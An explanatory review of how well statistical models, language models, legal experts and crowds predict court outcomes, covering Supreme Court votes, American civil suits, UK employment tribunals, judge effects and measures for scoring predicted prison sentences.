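The model and the experts predicted justices' votes about equally well, with 67% to 68% correct. On case outcomes, the model was right 75% of the time and the experts 59%, so the experts' mistakes must have fallen more often on the votes that decided the outcome. The 59% is the average for individual predictions. Taking the majority view of the experts on each case raises their accuracy to 66%, which closes almost half of the gap.

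The model beat the lawyers, but a forecaster also has to beat the rule of always answering "reverse". In the 2024 term that rule would have been right in 73% of cases. Stiglitz retrained the six-variable model on the terms since 2010 and tested it on 2024, and it got 72%. Unlike the original, this version did not use some justices' predicted votes to predict others', a method that works badly when the bench changes. A version trained only on the two preceding terms, when the bench was the same, got 70%.

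### Two centuries of votes and a crowd of players

Katz, Bommarito and Blackman's 2017 model, a random forest retrained every term, correctly predicted about 72% of votes and 70% of cases from 1816 to 2015, a much harder test than predicting a single term. But its inputs included when the court issued its decision, which is unknown at argument, and a long wait may be a sign that the justices disagree. When Stiglitz reran the model on the 2024 term, it got 75% of cases right with all its inputs and 73% with only those known at argument, the same as always predicting reversal. The two-point difference is about one case.

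Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019) added information about the oral argument and reported 74% accuracy for cases from 2005 to 2015. They split their cases at random between training and test sets, so the true accuracy is probably lower.

Human forecasters improved in the meantime. In 2009 the law professor Josh Blackman launched FantasySCOTUS, a free online league whose players predict how each justice will vote. In *Crowdsourcing Accurately and Robustly Predicts Supreme Court Decisions*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman analysed more than 600,000 predictions by over 7,000 players. They tested more than 275,000 ways of combining these players into a crowd and reported 80.8% accuracy on cases. With so many crowds to choose from, some will do well by luck, so the league's results from term to term are a safer guide. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy reported in *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka,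 Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025) that the crowd predicted 42 of 55 cases correctly (76.36%) in the 2024 term, down from 83.05% the term before, so "human-level" accuracy can evidently shift by nearly seven points from one term to the next.

The crowd did much better than the experts of 2002 partly because it had more information. The experts had to answer before oral argument, whereas FantasySCOTUS players can make predictions until the court releases its decision. They can listen to the argument, read commentary on it and notice how long the court is taking.

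Blackman and colleagues also built an algorithm for the league. In *Justice Alito*, a 2026 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Blackman recalls that the algorithm's accuracy peaked at roughly 70% around 2016, while the best players reached 85%. The team gave up because preparing the data for each case by hand took too long. Blackman now believes that anyone can get a far more accurate forecast by asking an AI agent, but offers no test of this.

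### How Stiglitz's model makes a forecast

Stiglitz wanted a model that could forecast a case as soon as oral argument ended, using only the case documents. The data cover about 1,000 decisions and 9,000 votes from the 2010 to 2024 terms. They start in the year Justice Kagan joined the court because older votes are less useful for predicting how the present justices will vote.

1. For each case, Stiglitz collects the lower court's decision, the briefs from the parties and from outside groups, and the transcript of the oral argument.
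2. Large language models extract the useful information. They describe what is legally at stake and what would follow from adopting one rule instead of another. The record also shows how often each justice questioned each side, whether the questions were friendly or hostile, and who interrupted whom. Feeding in the raw documents would have buried these signals in irrelevant detail.
3. Stiglitz fine-tunes Llama 3.1 on the votes from 2010 to 2023, with one case and one justice in each training example.
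4. The model gives a probability that each justice will vote to reverse in each 2024 case. It makes every prediction several times with random parts of the network switched off, and the average is the forecast.
5. A simulation turns the nine probabilities into a forecast for the case, by drawing nine votes 10,000 times and counting how often a majority reverses.

The last step depends on how closely the justices' votes move together. If each of the nine has a 60% chance of voting to reverse, at least five will do so 73% of the time when they vote independently, but only 60% of the time when they always vote as a bloc. Real justices are somewhere in between, so the simulation includes a common factor that pushes all nine votes in the same direction. Stiglitz set its strength using earlier data.

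Stiglitz excluded commentary, other people's forecasts and the decision date from the inputs. The table compares the result with other forecasts for the 2024 term.

| Forecaster | Votes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Six-variable model of 2004, retrained | 68% | 72% |
| Random forest of 2017, retrained | 68% | 75% |
| The same random forest, using only what was known at argument | 68% | 73% |
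| Stiglitz's fine-tuned model | 74% | 82% |
| Crowd of players | 81% | 76% |

The retrained older models scored at most three points above the always-reverse rule on cases, and one scored below it. Stiglitz's model is the only algorithm in the table that clearly beat the rule. It also beat the crowd on cases, but the crowd was well ahead on votes.

### What 56 cases can establish

The model got 46 of 56 cases right. If those 56 are a fair sample of the cases it might face, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 70% to 90%, which includes the crowd's 76% and the always-reverse rule's 73%. The crowd got 42 of 55 cases right, which gives an interval of about 64% to 86%.

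Intervals like these somewhat overstate the uncertainty, because the model and the rule predicted the same cases and can be compared case by case. The court reversed in 41 of the 56 cases. The model correctly predicted 39 of those reversals and 7 of the 15 affirmances, so it departed from the always-reverse rule in nine cases and was right in seven of them. If those nine predictions had been coin tosses, seven or more would have been right about 9% of the time. This is decent but not conclusive evidence that the model can identify some affirmances.

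The model's lead over the crowd is weaker still. In Stiglitz's table of 54 cases, which breaks down the results by how the justices split, the model got 44 right and the crowd 42. Even these counts are slightly uncertain, because the table allows for only three model errors in unanimous cases, while the text lists five unanimous affirmances that the model got wrong.

The crowd's advantage on votes is seven points over about 500 votes, so it is less likely to be luck. But forecasts of votes in the same case tend to be right or wrong together, so 500 votes provide less information than 500 separate cases would.

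Stiglitz acknowledges the small sample and calls for continuing assessment. The older algorithms scored about as well in 2024 as in the periods their developers had reported on, so the term doesn't seem to have been unusually easy. To narrow the interval to about five points either side, a researcher would need around 230 cases. Supreme Court Report's *October Term 2025* counts 57 argued cases with written opinions that term, so this would take about four years. By then the Court may have new justices, and the model would need retraining.

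The model's probabilities for case outcomes had a Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better), compared with 0.20 for giving every case a 73% chance of reversal. The model was right about every case in which it was at least 75% confident. If this holds in other terms of the Court, it would matter more to a lawyer than the overall accuracy.

### Could the model already have known the rulings?

Leakage is a worry even though Stiglitz trained only on earlier terms. But Llama 3.1 can't have read rulings from the 2024 term during its original training, because Meta released the model in July 2024 and the term began in October. Stiglitz also kept that term out of the fine-tuning.

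The weak point is the second step, in which other language models extracted the features. Stiglitz calls them "frontier LLMs" in a footnote but does not name them, say when their training data end or report any check for leakage. The paper dates from April 2026 and the 2024 term ended in summer 2025, so these models may have been trained on text about the rulings. Such a model might describe the winning side's argument as the stronger one, even if the prompt asked only what was at stake. Stiglitz writes in the appendix that there was "no model exposure" to the 2024 term, but this is in the account of the fine-tuning and doesn't show that the models that extracted the features were unexposed.

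Some of the results suggest that any leakage was small. The model got *TikTok v. Garland* wrong, a case in which the justices unanimously upheld a law against the video app in January 2025. The ruling was among the most widely reported of the term, so a leaking system should have got it right. Stiglitz also trained a version without any information from the oral argument, and it got only 71% of cases right, less than the always-reverse rule. If the features taken from the briefs had given away the outcomes, that version should have done better. This test doesn't rule out leakage through the features taken from the transcripts.

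Leakage could even have lowered the score. The extracting models had probably read about many of the rulings from 2010 to 2023, and the fine-tuned model may have learned to rely on hints about the outcomes that were missing in 2024.

Repeating the extraction with a language model whose training data end before October 2024 would be a direct test. Forecasting cases the court has not yet decided is an even better test, and Stiglitz has been doing this for the 2025 term on a public website.

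### What oral argument adds

Many political scientists have thought that oral argument has little effect on the result. Chief Justice John Roberts disagreed in a 2005 article, finding that the side asked more questions lost 86% of the 28 cases he examined. Stiglitz objects that such a figure has no baseline, since a good model might have forecast the same results from the briefs.

The version trained without the oral argument transcript serves as the baseline. Adding the transcript raised accuracy from 70% to 74% on votes and from 71% to 82% on cases. Most of the gain came from affirmances. The model correctly predicted 3 of the 15 affirmances without the transcript and 7 with it. When the model has little information, it predicts reversal, the usual outcome, but hostile questions to the petitioner's lawyer can lead it to predict affirmance instead.

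The gain varies a lot between justices. Accuracy rose by ten points or more for Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch. It barely changed for Kavanaugh, Barrett, Thomas and Alito, and fell slightly for some of them. Without the argument, accuracy for Gorsuch was about 55%, close to chance. Stiglitz suggests that Gorsuch's legal views are too intricate for the other inputs to capture, while Sotomayor and Jackson are open about which side they favour.

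Kirill Muzyka, the league's champion for 2024, told The Volokh Conspiracy that the predictions were also based mainly on oral arguments. Muzyka is a politics student from St Petersburg with no American legal training, and listens for friendly questions, because justices press both sides but rarely help the one they will vote against. Muzyka also finds Sotomayor and Jackson easy to read, and adds Alito, for whom the transcript did not help Stiglitz's model. A listener may notice something in the tone that counts of questions miss, though the model's results for a single justice are based on only about 55 votes.

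Betting odds also shift after oral argument. Before the hearing on President Trump's tariffs in November 2025, traders on Polymarket and Kalshi gave the government roughly a 40% chance of winning. Afterwards they gave it about 25%, and the government lost in February 2026.

Oral argument can mislead forecasters. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, gives the example of *Chatrie v. United States*. Police had asked Google which phones were near a bank at the time of a robbery. After the argument, the Associated Press reported that the justices seemed inclined to allow such requests. The Court then ruled 6–3 that obtaining Chatrie's location records was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which limits police searches.

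Justices' questions at oral argument would be just as useful to a forecaster if they only revealed decisions already made, so their usefulness does not show that advocates change the justices' minds. Muzyka attended the argument in *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, a case about religious parents and LGBT-themed lessons, and came away thinking that most of the justices had already made up their minds.

### Which justices and cases are easier

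Stiglitz found that the justices at the liberal extreme were the easiest to forecast, but those at the conservative extreme were not. The model got 86% of Sotomayor's and Jackson's votes right, compared with 77% of Roberts's, 70% of Thomas's and 67% of Alito's.

The model's mistakes suggest why conservative justices may be harder to predict. In *Thompson v. United States*, the Court considered whether a law against false statements to a bank regulator also covers statements that are misleading but true. The model predicted that Alito and Thomas would uphold the conviction, in keeping with their usual scepticism towards criminal defendants. Both voted to reverse, possibly because they read the word "false" literally. Stiglitz also notes that a conservative majority chooses most of the cases, so many of the hard ones divide conservatives. These cases affect forecasts of conservative justices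 more than forecasts of liberal ones.

The model correctly predicted eight of nine 6–3 rulings but only six of ten 7–2 rulings. It got 90% of the rulings issued in June right, compared with 67% of those from March to May. The court tends to leave its most controversial cases until the end of the term, and these often divide the justices along familiar lines, which makes them easier to forecast than technical disputes on which nobody has a strong prior view.

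Stiglitz treats predictability as a measure of how well the law guides people. The model got 11 of 12 cases on judicial power right and 6 of 10 on criminal procedure. These samples are far too small to show that the law on criminal procedure is less settled, since the 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 10 runs from about 31% to 83%.

The model's probabilities also bear on a 1984 theory by the economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein, who argued that parties settle the clear cases, so those that reach judgment should be close to even. Stiglitz found that the predicted chances of reversal cluster a little above 50%, with an average of 65% and very few near-certain losers. This fits the theory, given that the Court prefers to take cases it wants to reverse. But a model that lacks the information to tell cases apart would also give them middling chances. A stronger model might show that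 more of the results were foreseeable.

### Asking general-purpose language models

Fine-tuning may not be necessary. Haim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Court SuperForecasters?*, prompted several general-purpose language models to predict the 2023 term. Stiglitz reports that the models got between 76% and 82% of cases right, depending on the model, slightly below the crowd in the same term. The best one did about as well as Stiglitz's model, though in a different term. All the 2023 rulings were out by the summer of 2024, so a model's score counts as a forecast only if its training data end before then.

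*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued on the merits in the 2025 term. All four models came out before the term opened in October 2025, so the rulings can't have been in their original training data. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but Stillwell and Harrington conclude that the usual measures overstated their ability. Much of the models' accuracy on individual votes came from the justices' ordinary ideological alignment and had little to do with legal analysis of the case.

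A forecaster could read nothing about a case and always predict that the six Republican appointees will vote one way and the three Democratic appointees the other. If the court unanimously backs the side the six were predicted to favour, this forecaster gets the winner and six of the nine votes right. In a 6–3 case along party lines, the forecaster can get all nine right. Accuracy on votes alone can't distinguish this habit from an understanding of the dispute, so a fair baseline has to include ideology as well as the reversal rate.

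The habit also leads the models to predict too many ideologically divided decisions. Stillwell and Harrington found this especially in politically charged cases that the court resolved on narrow, often technical grounds. Unanimity is common at this court. Of the 54 cases from 2024 in Stiglitz's breakdown, 23 were unanimous and only nine were 6–3. In *Bouarfa v. Mayorkas*, an immigration case from that term, the justices ruled unanimously on a question of jurisdiction, although the subject might suggest a split. Stiglitz's model wrongly predicted a reversal.

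All four models date from 2025, and stronger ones have come out since. Better legal reasoning might improve forecasts most in technical cases, where ideology is a poor predictor.

Some forecasters have published their predictions before the ruling, so the outcome could not have leaked into them. On 17 June 2026, while *Chatrie* was pending, The National Law Review published forecasts from three commercial legal platforms: CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé. Each got the petition, the main briefs, part of the case record, the transcript and the same prompt. All three predicted that the court would reverse the lower court, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. They disagreed only about Kavanaugh and Barrett. The court then sided with Chatrie 6–3 on whether there had been a search, so two platforms had predicted one vote too few for him and the third had predicted one too many.

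That is a good result, since the press had expected the opposite outcome from the argument, but the article stresses that it covers only one case, with one run per platform. The court usually reverses, so a forecaster who knew nothing about the case would also have predicted a reversal.

*The Economist*'s SCOTUSbot simulates each justice using his or her votes, speeches and writings. The magazine's article *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* calls earlier versions "reasonably accurate" but gives no score. For the 2025 term, Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, invited people to compete against the bot on several major cases.

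*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a language model tested with web access can match the crowd by finding its public forecast and repeating it. This is a real risk for Supreme Court cases because FantasySCOTUS shows its players' combined predictions in real time. The paper proposes giving the model the crowd's forecast and measuring how much the model can improve on it.

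## Forecasts of trial courts, appeals and tribunals

The Supreme Court chooses the cases it hears, and almost everything about them is public. Ordinary courts take whatever cases people bring, and many end without a ruling on who was right, so a forecaster has to allow for that possibility.

### American civil cases, one filing at a time

The broadest evidence comes from a study by Lera and colleagues, whose model makes a new forecast of a win, loss or settlement at each filing. The study covers 102,721 American cases from 1996 to 2022 in seven areas of law, from torts (wrongs such as negligent injury) to bankruptcy.

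Lera and colleagues tested the model on the 20,545 cases with the latest start dates. The model had to choose among three outcomes without access to the judgment, and it predicted the correct one for 61% of the documents in those cases. Always predicting settlement, the most common outcome in the test set, would have been correct for 45%.

Accuracy varied widely between cases. Forecasts that put the probability of a loss above 90% were right for 95% of documents, close to the 97% for equally confident forecasts of a win. But the model was this confident for only about one document in twenty. When the probability was in the middle of the range, the model was right about half the time.

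The 61% is a share of documents, so a lawsuit with 40 filings counts 40 times as much as a lawsuit with one. Long lawsuits are harder to predict, so counting each case once might give a higher score. However, the sample contains only cases that have ended, and recent cases that have ended tend to be the quick ones, which may have raised the score. The test cases average seven documents each, compared with 8.4 for the training cases.

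The 61% also combines forecasts made at the first filing with forecasts made after the judge has ruled on a motion to dismiss the case or to decide it without a trial. Lera and colleagues included those rulings on purpose because a lawyer would use them too, but someone deciding whether to sue doesn't have them yet. When the researchers trained the model on some states and tested it on others, accuracy fell to 54%.

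The labels overstate how often plaintiffs lose. Many settlements are private and appear in the court's record only as voluntary dismissals, which Lera and colleagues had to count as losses for the plaintiff. In their data, 34% of cases are labelled as settlements, whereas a 2009 study by Eisenberg and Lanvers put the settlement rate at about two-thirds in two federal districts. A 95% chance of a "loss" therefore means a 95% chance that the record will show a dismissal or a judgment for the defendant, and the plaintiff may still have been paid to settle.

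### Why more information helps so little

Lera and colleagues also built a simpler model that used only basic facts, such as the court, the area of law, the types of party and the status of any motions. It was right for 58% of documents. Adding the text of the filings, the outcomes of similar earlier cases, and the records of the judge and law firms raised its accuracy to 61%.

To see where the extra information helped, they measured each forecast's uncertainty by its entropy, the sum of −*p* log *p* over the three probabilities. Entropy is 0 when the model assigns all the probability to one outcome and about 1.10 when it gives each outcome a third. A forecast of 70%, 20% and 10% has an entropy of 0.80. They then sorted the test documents into 15 equal groups, from the most certain forecasts to the least.

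In the most certain group, the two models disagreed on only 3% of documents, and in those disagreements the full model was right 90% of the time and the simple one 2%. In the least certain group, they disagreed on 45% of documents, and the simple model was right slightly more often. Lera and colleagues conclude that richer information improves forecasts of cases that are already fairly clear but does little for the hard ones.

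Part of this result comes from how the cases were sorted. They were grouped by the full model's uncertainty, so a case counts as easy whenever the full model is confident, even if the extra information is what made it confident. Sorting by the simple model's uncertainty would be a fairer test. The small overall gain of three points doesn't depend on the sorting.

Long lawsuits were already hard to predict at the first filing, and new filings did not, on average, make them easier to predict. Among lawsuits of the same final length, entropy stayed between about 0.82 and 0.84 throughout. Average entropy across all lawsuits rose from about 0.77 for the earliest documents to 0.88 for the latest because only long lawsuits have late documents. The parties themselves may still learn a great deal as a case goes on, for example from evidence that nobody files with the court.

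Tort cases were the most predictable, and state courts were more predictable than federal ones. Disputes over business, intellectual property and property were the least predictable, as were cases with a company on either side. The five most useful inputs all measured how often plaintiffs had won in the most similar earlier cases, which is close to how an experienced litigator assesses a new case.

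### The disputes that never reach a judgment

Most data sets leave out settlements, withdrawn claims, claims the other side never contests and rulings the court doesn't publish. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (Xie, Steffek and colleagues, 2024), for example, began with 52,339 UK Employment Tribunal cases from 2011 to 2023. Dropping cases with one-page decisions, many of which record a withdrawal or an employer who never responded, left 19,090. Removing those with too little information on the facts and claims left 14,582, or 28% of the original cases. In the test set, claimants won at least part of the case 54% of the time. That figure is a poor guide to a worker's chances on the day of filing, because most claims never reach a decision like these.

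The cases that get that far are not a random sample either. Priest and Klein theorized that cases reaching judgment will be close to even because of how the two sides bargain. Suppose a claim is worth $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $15,000. A plaintiff who sees a 70% chance of winning expects $55,000 from a trial after costs and will accept any offer above that. A defendant who puts the plaintiff's chance at 60% expects a trial to cost $75,000, so they can settle anywhere between those figures. If the defendant puts it at 30%, he will offer at most $45,000, and they go to trial. In this example they fail to settle whenever the plaintiff's estimate is more than 30 points above the defendant's.

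The two sides' estimates of the outcome are unlikely to differ enough to lead to a trial when the facts plainly favour one side. They are more likely to differ that much when the case could go either way under the law, because a small difference in how each side reads the evidence then changes its estimate a lot. So the cases that reach trial should be mostly the uncertain ones. Empirical studies support the idea that trials are a selected sample, though they don't find that plaintiffs win half of them everywhere. Later theorists have questioned how much anyone can infer from win rates.

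In the American data, about a quarter of the most predictable documents came from cases that settled. The share rose to more than half at low to intermediate uncertainty and fell to about a third among the least predictable. Priest and Klein's theory would predict the fall at the uncertain end, but it would also predict that clear cases settle most readily. Lera and colleagues suggest that in many clear cases there is nobody to bargain with, because a defendant who is bound to lose doesn't show up or a judge throws out a weak claim. They also point out that part of the pattern is arithmetic, since a near-certain forecast is nearly always of a win or a loss, while a maximally uncertain one gives settlement a probability of one third by definition.

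A model trained only on judgments estimates who would win if a judge decided the case. This estimate is useful in settlement negotiations, but the training cases are ones the parties failed to settle, and they may differ from the dispute being negotiated in ways that don't appear in any document.

### Complaints, briefs and lower-court rulings

Smaller studies have used documents that exist before the ruling. *ClassActionPrediction* (2022), by Semo and colleagues, uses plaintiffs' claims from US class actions, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of a large group. Medvedeva and McBride report its accuracy and the scores of three similar studies. For a much larger study, *Using deep learning to predict outcomes of legal appeals* (2022), de Menezes-Neto and Clementino trained three language models on 612,961 appeals from small-claims courts in one region of Brazil's federal court system.

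| Study | What the model reads | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *ClassActionPrediction* | Plaintiffs' claims | 67% accuracy |
| McConnell and colleagues (2021), on motions in civil cases | Complaints | 61% accuracy |
| Tippett and colleagues (2021) | Lawyers' briefs | Correlation of 0.48 |
| Waltl and colleagues (2017), on appeals | Lower-court rulings | F1 of 0.57 |
| de Menezes-Neto and Clementino | Lower-court rulings | Correlation of 0.37 |

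The correlation is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for forecasts no better than chance and 1 for perfect ones. If the two outcomes were equally common and forecasts were wrong equally often for each, 0.48 would correspond to an accuracy of about 74% and 0.37 to about 68%. The scores are therefore broadly similar, although the courts and questions are very different. Medvedeva and McBride note that complaints and briefs usually give one party's version, so they may lack facts that the judge will rely on.

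The Brazilian study also asked 22 highly skilled experts to predict outcomes. They scored 0.13, or about 56% accuracy on the same assumption, and all three models beat them. The models could draw on hundreds of thousands of decided appeals from the same courts, which no lawyer could match. Machine prediction probably works best in a setting like this, where a huge number of small disputes go to the same group of courts. Selection still matters, because the losing side doesn't appeal every case.

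### Employment tribunals and human experts

In the UK data, the experts did better than the models. Xie and colleagues asked two doctoral students in employment law to predict the outcome of 1,371 test cases: the claimant wins, partly wins, loses, or "other". The students and the models received the same two summaries, one of the facts, averaging 88 words, and a shorter one of the claims. GPT-4 had written both from the judgment, so this was not strictly a forecast.

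The table gives accuracy and an F1 score weighted by how common each outcome is. T5 is an older language model that the researchers trained on 11,838 of the cases. GPT-4 received two solved examples of a similar type and no training. The last column covers only the cases the experts had marked as difficult.

| Forecaster | Accuracy, all cases | F1, all cases | Accuracy, difficult cases |
|---|---|---|---|
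| Always "loses" | 45% | 0.28 | – |
| GPT-4 | 54% | 0.55 | 47% |
| T5 | 62% | 0.56 | 54% |
| Experts (average) | 69% | 0.67 | 48% |

T5 outperformed the experts on the difficult cases, but this doesn't show that it is better at hard cases in general. The experts picked those cases by marking where they felt unsure, so the set reflects what they found hard. A fair comparison would also include the cases where T5's predictions were least certain.

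Steffek (2026), one of the researchers, concludes in the conference slides *AI-based Court Outcome Prediction* that AI did better than humans on complex cases, meaning partial wins and "other". The evidence for this is thin. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.43 on partial wins, against 0.39 for the experts, but it did worse than they did on ordinary wins and losses. T5 found only 7% of the partial wins. The "other" group contained 11 cases.

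The choice of average also affects the ranking. If the four outcomes count equally, the experts score 0.48, GPT-4 0.44 and T5 0.38, so the experts' lead over GPT-4 shrinks to four points. This may partly explain why Watson and colleagues, who used that kind of average on individual claims from the same tribunal, found that a simple word-counting model scored higher than their experts.

Neither humans nor models could do very well on these summaries. The tribunal often decides a case in stages. It might first rule that a claimant counts as disabled, a win for the claimant, and months later reject the discrimination claim. The summaries don't always show which stage a judgment belongs to. The experts agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Since specialists with the same information differed this often, the summaries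 probably account for much of the shortfall. The models tested were those available in 2024, and newer ones might do better.

### Does it matter which judge decides?

Lawyers often say that the judge matters more than the law, and two large studies seem to disagree on whether this is true. Zambrano studied child custody because French law lists factors for the judge to consider without ranking them. Using 18,937 appeal rulings, he trained a separate model for each of 13 judges who had made more than 300 rulings, and a general model on the other judges' rulings. The best single-judge model had an F1 score of 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the best general model.

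The first of those two numbers is for the model of a judge with the pseudonym Orillon, which was tested on 63 rulings. The second is for a different type of model, tested on 2,376 rulings by other judges. In a second run, with the training data balanced differently, Orillon's model scored 86.54%, and the general model of the same type scored 88.59% on the same 63 rulings.

Comparing both kinds of model on each judge's own rulings is more informative. The single-judge models did better for all 13 judges with random forests, and for nine judges with each of the other two methods. Their lead averaged about three to six points across the judges, depending on the method.

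Even that is probably too generous. Zambrano counts each child as a separate ruling, so his 18,937 rulings come from only 10,306 cases. Siblings have the same parents and often the same outcome. Each judge's test set is almost exactly a fifth of that judge's rulings, which suggests that he split the data by child and not by family. One sibling could then be in the training set and another in the test set. That would help the single-judge model but not the general model, which was trained on other judges' families. Most of the 13 judges also sat at a single court, so a model of one judge partly reflects local habits and the local population.

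Zambrano intended to use only facts that a lawyer could know in advance, but a language model extracted them from the judgments, and he checked only the outcomes it extracted. Judges differ in which facts they write down. If a judge mentions a father's working hours mainly when refusing him custody, a model trained on that judge's rulings can learn this drafting habit and score well without capturing how the judge decides. Zambrano also does not describe splitting the training and test cases by date.

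Lera and colleagues had cleaner inputs. Their model used the plaintiff win rate in similar earlier cases before the same judge for each filing. Information on judges and law firms contributed the least of their three groups of inputs, and all the extra information together, including the text, added only three points. They caution that the outcomes of similar earlier cases may already reflect a judge's influence.

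These results are compatible, since the judge's identity plausibly matters more in custody appeals than in ordinary American lawsuits, perhaps by a few points. In a custody appeal, a judge picks one of three arrangements with little guidance from the law, whereas the parties to an ordinary lawsuit often settle or drop the case, so the judge may never choose between them. At the European Court of Human Rights, a model that used only the judges' surnames reached 65% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

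Steffek also reports a gain in predicting UK Employment Tribunal decisions. A model that took account of judges' patterns and the type of decision reached an F1 score of 65.21, 5.1 points above the best alternative. The gain came mostly from partial wins and "other" outcomes. Because the model combined both kinds of information, the gain can't all be attributed to judges' patterns, and the earlier summaries often left the type of decision unclear.

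Asylum decisions show the largest differences between judges. *When Fairness Isn't Statistical* (Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta, 2025), as summarised by Zambrano, found that grant rates varied widely by judge, date and court. The study's model had an F1 score of 89.8%, and the judge's identity affected its predictions more than the grounds for persecution or the assessment of the applicant's credibility. This score does not measure forecasting, because the model used the decision-maker's own assessment of credibility. When the study kept only six judges, three who granted asylum very often and three who almost never did, the score rose to 93.8%. A rise was close to guaranteed, because the judge's name is then nearly enough to predict the outcome.

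Without random assignment, the gaps don't prove that the same applicant would do better before another judge, since judges may receive different cases. Barale and colleagues found that vulnerable groups went disproportionately to the three judges who rarely granted asylum. Chen and Eagel's 2017 asylum forecasts, which used weather and news, were 79% accurate, but how impressive that is depends on the refusal rate. If judges refused 70% of the applicants in the sample, always answering "refused" would be 70% accurate, only nine points lower.

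Since 2019, French law has made it a crime to reuse judges' names to analyse, compare or predict their professional behaviour, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. A French lawyer therefore could not legally look up how Orillon is likely to rule. To stay within the law, Zambrano replaced the names with random dictionary words and kept them apart from the outcomes.

### Lawyers' own forecasts

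A model that is right 61% of the time may still be useful if lawyers do worse. Lera and colleagues cite research finding that lawyers' assessments of their own cases are often poorly calibrated (Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues, 2010) and that parties who reject a settlement offer are often worse off after trial (Kiser and colleagues, 2008). Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) found that people's views of a fair outcome tend to favour their own side.

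Some of this overconfidence comes from selection. Suppose lawyers' estimates are right on average but sometimes too high or too low. Cases settle when both sides are too pessimistic and go to trial when one side is far too optimistic, and that side tends to be disappointed. Tried cases would then show overconfident lawyers even if lawyers as a whole were well calibrated. Kiser and colleagues studied negotiations that had failed, so selection is especially likely to affect their result. The clients in those cases would still have done better to accept the offer.

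The experts in the Brazilian and British studies are poor substitutes for practising lawyers. They represented nobody, so they had no reason to favour one side, but the British experts had only a short summary, while a lawyer would have the whole file and would have met the client and the witnesses. A direct comparison would require asking the lawyers on both sides for a probability at each filing and scoring their answers alongside the model's. Lera and colleagues collected no lawyers' forecasts for their cases, so the 61% can't be compared with how well lawyers would have done.

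Such a model could help most when the two sides disagree widely about a case whose outcome is clear from the record, because a neutral forecast of 95% is hard to dispute. But by Priest and Klein's reasoning, the sides are most likely to disagree widely in uncertain cases, where the outcome the model rates as more likely is correct only about half the time.

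## Predicting the length of a sentence

A model that predicts who wins chooses between two or three answers, but a prison term can be any number of months. The law often narrows the range only a little, so a model can identify the offence correctly and still be years off. In China, intentionally causing a minor injury carries six months to three years in prison, and a serious injury three to ten years. Dutch judges have even more freedom. According to *Investigating sentence severity with judicial open data* (Hartel, van Wegberg and van Staalduinen, 2021), the minimum for every offence is one day, the maximum can reach 30 years, and the guidelines are not binding.

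A small detail, such as a provincial threshold, can change a sentence substantially. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Deng, who took 50,000 yuan from a victim by pretending to own timber. Chinese law punishes fraud involving a "large" amount with up to three years in prison and fraud involving a "huge" amount with three to ten. Hunan's high court treats 50,000 yuan as huge, so Deng faced at least three years. He confessed and repaid the victim, who forgave him, and the court gave him the three-year minimum. An older system that looked up statutes and earlier cases, but not Hunan's rules, predicted one to two years.

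Researchers do not have access to many relevant facts. Dutch judges consider an offender's personal circumstances, such as having a job or a home, but the courts anonymise the judgments they publish. Police files and probation reports stay private, and some courts even leave out the offender's year of birth.

Many prison terms are short and a few are very long. *Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network* (2019) uses 238,749 Chinese cases with terms from 1 to 240 months. About 22% of the cases involve several charges, each needing its own prediction. If nine of ten defendants get 12 months and the other gets 240, a model that always predicts 12 months is exactly right 90% of the time but has a mean absolute error of 22.8 months.

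### Scoring a prediction in months

Because exact matches are rare, many Chinese studies sort sentences into ranges, typically ten, from six months or less to more than ten years. A prediction counts as correct if it falls in the same range as the actual sentence. *LegalChainReasoner* (2025) argues that the boundaries are often arbitrary and that the ranges hide real differences between cases. For example, predicting 11 years for a 20-year term counts as correct, but predicting ten years and one month counts as wrong if the actual term is ten years.

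The alternative is to score the predicted number of months directly, but the result then depends heavily on the choice of measure. If a model predicts 12 months for a 6-month sentence and 126 months for a 120-month sentence, both predictions are six months too long, but the first is 100% too long and the second is 5% too long.

| Measure | Actual 6, predicted 12 | Actual 120, predicted 126 |
|---|---|---|
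| Exact match | Wrong | Wrong |
| Range of months | Wrong | Wrong |
| Absolute error | 6 months | 6 months |
| Percentage error | 100% | 5% |
| Percentage error with an allowance for discretion | 100% | 0% |
| Difference between logarithms | 0.62 | 0.05 |

Dai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) allow for judicial discretion in *Judicial Sentencing Prediction Based on Hybrid Models and Two-Stage Learning Algorithms* by ignoring any error of up to 20% of the actual sentence or two months, whichever is larger. The 20% comes from China's sentencing guidelines and the two months from interviews with judges. Under this rule, a prediction of 144 months for a 120-month sentence would count as perfect.

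The last row uses the natural logarithm of the sentence plus one. *LegalChainReasoner* uses the root mean square error as well as the mean absolute error. The root mean square error is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count for more. Errors of 0 and 12 months have the same mean absolute error as errors of 6 and 6 months, but their root mean square error is 8.5 months instead of 6.

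Percentage error also favors low guesses. A prediction that is too short can't be more than 100% off, but one that is too long can be off by any amount. If a defendant is equally likely to get 6 or 24 months, guessing 6 gives an average percentage error of 37.5% and guessing 24 gives 150%, even though both guesses are off by an average of 9 months.

### Regression on the offence and the record

Criminologists have long used linear regression to predict sentences. The regression estimates how many months each recorded fact about a case, such as the offence, the offender's age or the prior convictions, adds or removes on average. Criminologists usually report R², the share of the variation in sentence length that the regression accounts for. If sentences have a standard deviation of 24 months, the typical error (the root mean square) is about 19 months at an R² of 0.39 and about 9 months at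 an R² of 0.86.

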